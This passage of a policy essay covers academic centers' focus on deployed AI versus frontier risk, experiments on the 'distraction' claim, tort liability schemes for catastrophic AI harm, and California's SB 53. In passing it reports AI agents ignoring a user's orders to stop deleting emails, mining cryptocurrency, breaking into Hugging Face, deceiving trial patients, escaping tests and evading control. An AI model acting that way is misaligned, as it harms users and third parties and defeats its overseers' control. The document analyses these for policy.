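
Berkman Klein's director, Urs Gasser, gave a simpler reason in February 2017, a month after the fund's announcement. He told a student reporter for The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", a phrase the reporter took to mean the humanlike machines of science fiction films. Gasser was more concerned about technology that had an important effect on people's lives "right now". He asked whether judges and banks were using algorithms that treated minorities unfairly, and whether social media was spreading fake news in ways that changed democracy.

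These were reasonable priorities for the time. ProPublica had published its analysis of COMPAS nine months earlier. In 2016 a driver had died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, and false stories had spread on social media during the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Biased bail scores already existed, whereas no AI agent could yet take on almost any office task. One of the initiative's funders, Martin Tisné of Luminate, told Etulain and colleagues that the field "hadn't taken shape at all".

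If the centers favored deployed systems because of the state of the technology, scholars should have changed their views as it changed, and some did. Josh Joseph is the clearest case. For its 2024–25 update, the Berkman Klein Center asked six technologists to name the AI problems society was least ready for, and published their answers as "The Wolves Closest to the Sled". Joseph, then a fellow at the center, thought AI agents were "too brittle" for ordinary people to rely on. He had asked a new Google research tool to draft a syllabus for a course on agents and the law, and it had replied that it couldn't help. He doubted that more computing power and better data would solve such problems, and he worried that users would dismiss AI as hype and miss its benefits.

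By 2026 Joseph was the center's chief AI scientist. With Zittrain and Alexander Pascal, the center's executive director, he organized a closed workshop on the legal and technical problems of increasingly autonomous systems. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* attributes the event to the recent attention to Claude Code, a coding agent. That March, a commentary in Fortune (2026) listed three incidents from a three-week period. In one, an agent deleted emails in bulk while its user, a safety director at Meta, repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in November Joseph and his colleagues released their framework for dangerous agents that nobody owns.

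Still, others who saw the same technology in 2016 and 2017 thought that what later systems might do was serious enough to prepare for. Scherer and Tutt planned agencies for AI that didn't yet exist, and the students at Harvard started their project when no general-purpose agent was close to being built. The state of the technology makes Gasser's choice look sensible, but it doesn't explain why so few people at the centers studied future systems as a separate subject.

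The centers also adjusted slowly. ChatGPT had been available for two years when Berkman Klein collected its "wolves". The other five technologists talked about job losses, recording by self-driving cars, false videos, AI's demand for energy, and disinformation. None of them chose a catastrophe or a loss of control as their main concern. This was partly because the center had asked about imminent problems, but the center had chosen that question itself.

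### The case that future AI is a distraction

Some scholars declined on principle to focus on fears about AI's future. Kate Crawford, who co-founded the research institute AI Now, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known argument for this position in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in the journal *Nature* in October 2016. They argued that such fears were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. Calo also posted the article's opening on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

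The centers' main evidence was how little anyone knew about deployed systems. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, but researchers had no agreed way to measure its effects on people over time. One program learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as having needed further care. A programmer who looked only at the data could have missed the error, because finding it required knowing how the hospital worked.

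Crawford and Calo considered the usual responses valuable but insufficient. Companies fixed problems after a public outcry, as Facebook did when it restored a famous Vietnam War photograph its nudity rules had excluded. Designers asked future users about their values, but generally assumed the product would go ahead. Philosophers debated whether a self-driving car should hit one person to save five, which doesn't help a city decide whether to invest in self-driving cars or buses. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from many disciplines to trace a system's effects on everyone involved, from the first idea to its regulation. They urged governments, foundations and companies to pay for this, and the Harvard and MIT initiative began three months later.

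The strongest version of this argument rests on the limits of research time and money, and doesn't depend on advanced AI being impossible or even far away. In 2016, a team that spent a year on the pneumonia program could find a mistake and perhaps save lives, while a team working on superintelligence had no machine on which to test its conclusions. Crawford and Calo also wanted someone to ask, before anyone was injured, whether a system should be built at all.

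The weak point in the centers' argument is the claim that concern about superintelligence distracted researchers from deployed systems. The centers showed that deployed systems needed much more study, but they gave no evidence that researchers worried about superintelligence would otherwise have studied them. Those researchers might have worked on pandemics or mathematics instead.

Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology went further in March 2022, when Tucker (2022) announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* that its staff would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". She began with the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed a game in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool the average questioner at least 30%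 of the time after five minutes, and that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Tucker thought that only the second prediction had come true, and that technology companies' marketing was largely responsible.

She cited interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a research group that studies how people understand public issues. Many of the public's misconceptions fell into two categories: people didn't know what AI was, and they assumed it was smarter than they were. Some saw predictive algorithms as a kind of fortune-telling. People who think this way are unlikely to ask who built a system or whether it works, which suits the companies that sell it and the governments that want it for surveillance.

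Under the new rules, Georgetown's staff would explain specifically what a technology does, say what official or corporate secrecy keeps them from knowing, name the company responsible, and attribute actions to people. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people seeking unemployment benefits, they would write that states hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software. The second version is much more useful to a lawyer because it identifies a contract that the public can request, a product that someone can test, and a company to question when an applicant is wrongly refused.

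The rule about attributing actions to people is harder to follow when nobody chose the result. Writing that OpenAI's staff broke into Hugging Face would be false, because none of them intended it. OpenAI was still responsible for the agents, but an accurate account has to describe what the agents did and why their builders failed to prevent it. People worried about frontier risk had been asking about such failures for years.

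Conviction explains part of the preference for deployed systems that clients and money cannot. Georgetown's staff chose this position freely and published their reasons. The evidence of conviction is weaker for the other centers. Gasser said what Berkman Klein was less focused on but did not call it harmful, and the center invited Askell to speak two years later.

Some of the reluctance came from older convictions about the internet, where Zittrain had long favored openness over government control. He told the Berkman Klein Center's interviewer that Lessig and Yo Shavit, a former Harvard graduate student, wanted to regulate the computing power needed to train the largest models. Zittrain was "deeply skeptical". He thought the plan would give the government too much power to watch private technology if it worked, and he expected developers to get around it by using other hardware or spreading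 the work over many machines. He conceded that it might suit special dangers from the most powerful models.

Critics also suspected that frightening stories served the AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing legislators toward remote problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this suspicion into two claims, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and that the hype then draws attention away from present harms. The first may be wrong about the cause, since ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. The second doesn't necessarily follow, because companies also worry about immediate harms that damage their brands. OpenAI's agreements limiting what people could say about the company restricted discussion of every kind of harm, which counts against the theory that it used fear of extinction as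 cover. The suspicion still has some basis, because executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument answers the complaint that the danger is speculative, but it doesn't establish how much of a research budget should go to studying that danger.

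The two kinds of harm also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If recommendation software spreads false medical advice, for example, a pandemic could kill more people. Experts' worries are similarly mixed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the next five years. Even the leading answers were far from a consensus. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of the experts, concentration of power by 23.5%, and disinformation by 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

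### Testing the distraction claim

For years both sides argued, with little evidence, about whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested this on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

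Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

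For the most part, people who read stories about extinction did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, which is evidence against the idea that such stories crowd out present concerns. The stories raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also raised ratings for immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third study that increase was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

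In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for it, and with so many tests, one or two would probably look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After adjustment for this, the p-value, a measure of how easily chance alone could produce such a result, was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, also within the range of chance. A large distracting effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

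The experiments have limits that matter for this dispute. Participants read a few headlines once, while the public debate has gone on for years. They came from an online panel, and the samples were balanced only for ideology and gender. Participants could also raise their rating for one subject without lowering another, for example by moving extinction from six to seven while leaving bias at eight. But a foundation with $10 million to spend, or a congressional committee with ten days for hearings, has to take money or time from one subject to give it to another.

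*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. In its view, the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for AI governance can obscure documented harms.

The limited evidence about institutions gives little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs. The next month, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Federal enforcement of disparate impact law collapsed in 2025, but the Trump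 administration objected to that law for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. None of this shows what governments and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, campaigners against frontier risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

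### What later progress changed

Several of the centers' arguments included judgments about what computers could do, and some of those judgments are now plainly wrong. Other judgments in the same works have held up, usually because they were about the people using the technology.

| Judgment | Later development | Argument that didn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Citron, 2008: software can only apply fixed rules | Language models can read a statute and reason about how it applies | People need reasons for a decision and a way to contest it |
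| Tucker, 2022: no computer is close to passing reliably for a human | A language model did so in a 2025 experiment | The public should know which company built a system and what it does |
| Joseph, 2024–25: agents are too brittle, and more computing power and data won't fix them | Agents carried out a break-in that nobody had ordered | A product should do what its users ask |

The 2025 experiment followed Turing's game closely. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had each questioner chat for five minutes with a person and a computer at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 30% Turing had predicted. Tucker's case for naming the company is, if anything, stronger now, because a person who can't tell that a machine is answering has more need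 to know who is behind it.

Gasser called certain risks longer-term but made no prediction that events could refute. Nine years passed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Crawford and Calo's pneumonia example also still holds. A far more capable model trained on the same hospital records could make the same mistake unless someone told it why the asthma patients were missing.

The claim about priorities has held up less well. In 2016 it was fair to say that researchers could test a bail score but not a superintelligence. By 2026 they could test frontier models for dangerous abilities and study agents that had escaped control. Work on frontier risk therefore no longer has to be guesswork, though the case for examining deployed systems remains as strong as it was.

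In 2026, Pascal accepted much of this. He told Harvard Magazine that catastrophic risk "warrants serious attention", but that policymakers focus disproportionately on frontier models. Most people will encounter AI through their bank, doctor, employer or school, and he wants more work on those uses. He would have governments decide what the technology should be for, then set incentives and hold developers accountable, and worry less about writing separate rules for each kind of system. He thinks officials can do this without deep technical knowledge, and that they shouldn't accept that superhuman AI is inevitable or that they can't influence its development.

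He doesn't want them to wait for certainty either. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology seems too new to regulate until it is too established to change, and said that social media had shown the harm in waiting. Governments can treat AI like other products and still act before it causes harm, because some products already need approval before use. An airline, for example, can't carry passengers in a new type of plane until the government has certified the design. Pascal's disagreement with the scholars of frontier risk is therefore mostly about how to divide attention, and his own center still gives more of it to everyday uses.

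## Can the threat of lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

Scholars of deployed AI systems and scholars of frontier risk both want injured people to be able to sue AI companies. But lawsuits may not give a developer enough reason to prevent a disaster, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has.

### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But a court can collect only what the firm owns, and shareholders don't have to make up the rest, so the firm can lose at most $10 billion. Its expected liability is 1% of that, or $100 million.

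A safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the risk. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $50 million in expected liability. If the firm cares only about money, it will decline the safeguard.

Real managers have other motives, including conscience and the fear that a pandemic could kill them too. Some developers also have far more to lose. Google's parent company, for example, is worth trillions of dollars. But much of an AI company's value lies in its expected profits, which might vanish before the victims could collect damages.

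### Weil's damages for unrealized risk

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through smaller cases that courts can handle. Under the plan, which Weil summarizes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, developers would face strict liability for a class of AI harms, so a victim wouldn't have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as demolition, and Weil thinks they could extend it to training and releasing unpredictable AI systems.

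Juries could then add punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Current law allows them only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop that requirement and let juries count harm that the developer risked but didn't cause. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, who fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, or it wouldn't have deployed it. The case therefore exposes a flaw that could have led to something much worse.

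Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the award in each case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how much preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

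The formula follows from the requirement that a developer should expect to pay N in total across all the smaller cases that might arise. For the $10 billion firm, a catastrophe would leave $990 billion unpaid, and N is 1% of that, or $9.9 billion. Suppose the drug trial is the only smaller case that could arise, with a 50% chance of causing $20 million in injuries. Then 50% of the award must equal $9.9 billion, so the award is $19.8 billion. The formula gives the same answer because CT is half of $20 million, which makes CP ÷ CT equal 2, and EP ÷ EA is 1 when there is only one case.

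Weil later describes CT differently, as the compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CP ÷ CT is 1 and the award is $9.9 billion. The firm would have a 50% chance of paying it, so its expected payment would be $4.95 billion, half of what Weil's aim requires.

The $19.8 billion award is nearly twice what the firm owns, so the judgment-proof problem also arises in the smaller case. The table compares the punitive damages the firm would expect to pay with and without full insurance, leaving out the cost of precautions.

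| Precaution | Expected award, if someone can pay it in full | Expected payment by the firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.9 billion | $5 billion |
| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | $4.95 billion | $4.95 billion |
| Halves only the chance of the smaller case | $9.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

Without insurance, the firm gains $2.5 billion by making the smaller case less likely but almost nothing by making a catastrophe less likely. So it might, for example, stop selling to hospitals and release the same dangerous model to everyone else. An insurer that had to pay the whole award would care about the catastrophic risk too, since that risk determines the size of the award. If the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected award, the safeguard would save the firm $4.95 billion, more than its $1 billion cost. If the firm still couldn't afford the policy, it couldn't release the model.

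### The case for negligence

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that lawsuits should have a smaller role. If they had to choose, they would probably rely on regulation. But negligence law already applies to frontier developers, and it covers harm that other kinds of liability may miss. In one of their examples, published two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model escapes from a test and spreads a computer worm. Ramakrishnan later pointed out that products liability may not cover such an escape, because the developer hasn't sold the model to anyone.

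Reasonable care depends partly on what other developers do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If four labs test whether their models can help a novice make a pathogen and a fifth skips the test, survivors can point to the other four as proof that the test was practical. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this already gives voluntary AI standards legal force.

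But companies can't escape liability just because their whole industry is careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. Following a safety regulation doesn't guarantee protection from liability either, unless a legislature says it does.

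Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, a developer worth less than $1 trillion has no reason to prefer a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage to a 1% risk of $5 trillion, because either would ruin it. Under a negligence rule, it might owe nothing if it had taken enough care.

He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose among three safety programs. For each program, the table adds its cost to the developer's expected liability, assuming the developer knows which program a jury would accept as reasonable.

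| Program | Cost | Risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if "advanced" is enough | Total under negligence, if only "comprehensive" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

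Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, provided juries would accept that as enough. The comprehensive program would be best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million in expected harm. But if courts required it, the developer would go back to the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps with precautions that are cheap compared with the developer's assets. Even under negligence, the $10 billion firm wouldn't buy its safeguard, because escaping liability completely would save it only $100 million.

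Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the smaller role for lawsuits. He argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He thinks negligence is too weak because a court asks which precaution the developer left out, and sometimes the only effective precaution is not to build the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat a release as careless in itself. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's position is more convincing for a model with known dangers than for one whose dangers were unknown.

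### Who would insure a catastrophe

Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor owners carry coverage and capped their liability. The owners' insurance and the contributions they must make after an accident at any reactor now total roughly $16 billion, which is less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

Weil's plan would burden insurers less, since they would pay large awards after small accidents rather than the full cost of a catastrophe. They would still need to estimate a risk with no record of past losses. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a market for AI insurance is emerging, but some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he finished the research before joining it.

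Investors could supply some of the missing money. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Another proposal, on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier firms share responsibility for each other's catastrophes, giving each a reason to share safety tools with its rivals. Ten firms worth $10 billion each could then pay $100 billion, only a tenth of the hypothetical $1 trillion loss.

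Insurers might prevent harm as well as pay for it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that insurers have spread good practices, funded safety research and audited their customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more cautious because some researchers think people often overstate how closely insurers supervise their customers. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion also has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion.

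### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

The Supreme Court has held that due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Patients in the drug trial who received $20 million in compensation could therefore usually expect no more than about $180 million in punitive damages, whereas Weil's award is 990 times their compensation.

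In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. The award Weil proposes would be based almost entirely on harm to such people, and on harm that never happened.

*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) provides a partial answer. The Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. A statute that set out in advance how courts would calculate damages would also help, since the Court's limits are partly meant to ensure that defendants have fair warning. But Congress can't override due process, and an award of $19.8 billion for a $20 million injury would be very hard to defend.

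A court would also have to trust the estimate of N. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and estimate how likely it is to do so. They would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. If one expert put the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, the award would be $19.8 billion by the first estimate and $1.98 billion by the second.

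State law is another obstacle to the insurance half of the plan. California and New York generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages, because the penalty is supposed to hurt the wrongdoer. A legislature that adopted the damages Weil proposes would have to change that rule too.

Congress could avoid much of this trouble by charging developers for a model's risk when they release it. But officials would then have to estimate that risk in advance, which is also the hardest part of licensing.

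### Proof, delay and disasters without warning

After an engineered pandemic, survivors suing the developer would have to show which model the attacker used and that the attack would have failed without it. Logs could help if the attacker used the developer's own service, but there might be none if the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their models for anyone to download. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the model was careless.

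A developer may still be liable when an attacker uses its model to commit a crime. Courts often excuse defendants from liability for misuse they couldn't foresee, but AI companies have been warning about such misuse. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would make it hard for the company to convince a jury that this misuse was unforeseeable.

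Like the bakery, victims would also have trouble proving that a missing precaution would have prevented the injury, and Weil counts this against negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In 1980 California's highest court let women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, sue manufacturers for damages in proportion to each company's market share, because the women couldn't tell which company had made the pills. A similar rule could help pandemic survivors sue the labs. It might be unfair, though, because an attacker would probably choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and labs with better safeguards would have to pay part of the damages.

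Courts can also take years or even decades to decide a tort case. Weil responds that legislatures should announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first serious case, so that developers can plan for them.

The threat of bankruptcy can even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for. While the lawsuits are pending, its best hope may be to rush out a more powerful model and earn enough to survive. He suggests that legislatures could make executives personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had failed to hire independent investigators. The executives would still have something to lose, but their personal wealth would cover very little of the damage.

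Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the developers who most underestimate the dangers of their models are the most likely to release them, because they don't expect to be sued. Compulsory insurance would help, since a company would have to convince an insurer, as well as itself, that its model was safe.

None of this works if the first accident kills everyone or destroys the courts. Weil concedes that his plan wouldn't work well if smaller accidents were rare, or if developers expected them to be. It can deter a large disaster only when the same flaw is likely to cause a smaller one first. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control would cause no earlier accident for victims to sue over.

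This is the strongest reason not to rely on liability alone, and Ramakrishnan has moved toward that view. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on torts instead. By 2026 he had changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

### Liability rules in 2025 and 2026

American lawmakers have adopted little of Weil's plan. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those laws may still affect lawsuits, because a plaintiff can use a developer's failure to keep its published safety promises as evidence of negligence. California's AB 316, which bars developers from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect in 2026.

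The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and few precedents show how a court would divide blame between a developer and a user.

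Several proposals in Congress would strengthen it:

- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on products liability.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. If that extended to state tort law, it could remove many of the suits that liability's supporters rely on.
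- Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models over misuse, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable to third parties.

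The European Union has gone further for AI products in general. Its revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, although it abandoned a directive on AI liability in 2025.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, comes closer to Weil's first proposal. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But the group's summary mentions no compulsory insurance and no damages for unrealized risk, so the $10 billion firm would still have only $100 million in expected liability.

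*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the opposite. Government-approved private bodies would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection can discourage companies from doing more than the rules require.

### Evidence that liability changes conduct

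There is little direct evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes frontier developers more careful. Ramakrishnan thinks the industry may take some risks seriously partly because it fears lawsuits, and notes that Anthropic delayed a model's public release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. But Anthropic also had customers and a reputation to protect. He also cites studies of other industries, which found that bad publicity from lawsuits deters companies more than damages do, and that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls.

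A clearer test would come if a legislature adopted strict liability or compulsory insurance for frontier models. If developers then bought safeguards they had previously rejected, and cited the new law in their internal records as the reason, liability would have made a difference. Insurance prices would also provide evidence. If insurers charged less for models that passed independent tests, and labs improved their models to get the discount, insurance would be encouraging safety. If every lab paid the same price, insurance would only be spreading the cost. If the judgment-proof theory is right, richer developers will also spend more on safety than poorer ones with equally dangerous models, other things being equal.

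The case for using liability to prevent a catastrophe would be weaker if developers responded to a large verdict by running fewer tests for dangerous abilities or by keeping the results to themselves. It would also be weaker if small accidents became rarer but independent testers found the models just as likely to deceive people as before. That would suggest that developers had learned to avoid lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely.

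## What frontier AI laws took from each view

The American frontier AI laws grew out of SB 1047, a failed California bill that Lessig had supported. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It also would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that any rules had to be based on evidence and able to change with the technology. He then asked three academics to propose an approach: Cuéllar, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who leads Berkeley's college of computing.

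### The California report

The group published its conclusions in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Many people from the centers worked on it. Ho and Zittrain were senior advisers, and the reviewers of the draft included Mulligan, Samuelson, Lessig, Joseph and Weinstock. Salib and Geistfeld also reviewed it.

Newsom had asked for evidence, but nobody had yet seen a frontier model cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues replied that evidence includes sound prediction, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. They also cited three historical cases. Researchers had warned about weak security on the early internet for years before 1988, when a student's program spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking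 was harmful while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such predictions speculative.

The oil example fits frontier AI better than the tobacco example, because Exxon's evidence was a forecast, whereas smokers were already dying. Some commenters on the draft objected to both examples because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. The working group accepted that the motives might differ but thought it was too early to know whether the companies would keep their promises.

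Its case for transparency starts from how little those companies disclosed. A 2024 index scored 14 major developers on what they told the public, and they averaged 34% on training data, 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of their models in use. If developers had to publish their safety practices, a journalist or a rival could see which company was doing less than the others, and that company would have a reason to improve.

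Companies can still publish misleading claims, so the group also wanted outsiders to check them, an approach it called "trust but verify". Because many developers' terms of service forbid the necessary tests, the group supported legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

Employees can also reveal what a company leaves out, but whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts. A lab that skips a safety test required by its own policy may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that legislators consider covering such reports.

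They took incident reporting from aviation, medicine and computer security. Accident reports can show officials dangers that legislators had not listed. The group recommended requiring developers to report a short list of serious events at first, and letting the public send reports too. It acknowledged that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it. The report's eight principles include neither licensing nor new rules on liability.

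### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The bakery's $30,000 loss is far too small to meet this definition.

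A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects its models from theft. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must follow its own framework, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group.

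The company sets the standard it must meet. Suppose a lab decides to add extra safeguards when a model scores 80% on a test of pathogen knowledge, instead of 60%. The lab must publish the change and its justification within 30 days, but no official can reject the new cutoff under SB 53 merely because the justification is weak. The state can act if the lab makes a materially false or misleading statement or ignores its published cutoff. An agency that changed a care formula would also have to give reasons, but a court could strike down the new formula if those reasons were bad.

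Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The list of reportable incidents is short, as the working group advised, and most entries require physical injury or a realized catastrophe. Even the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. It apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

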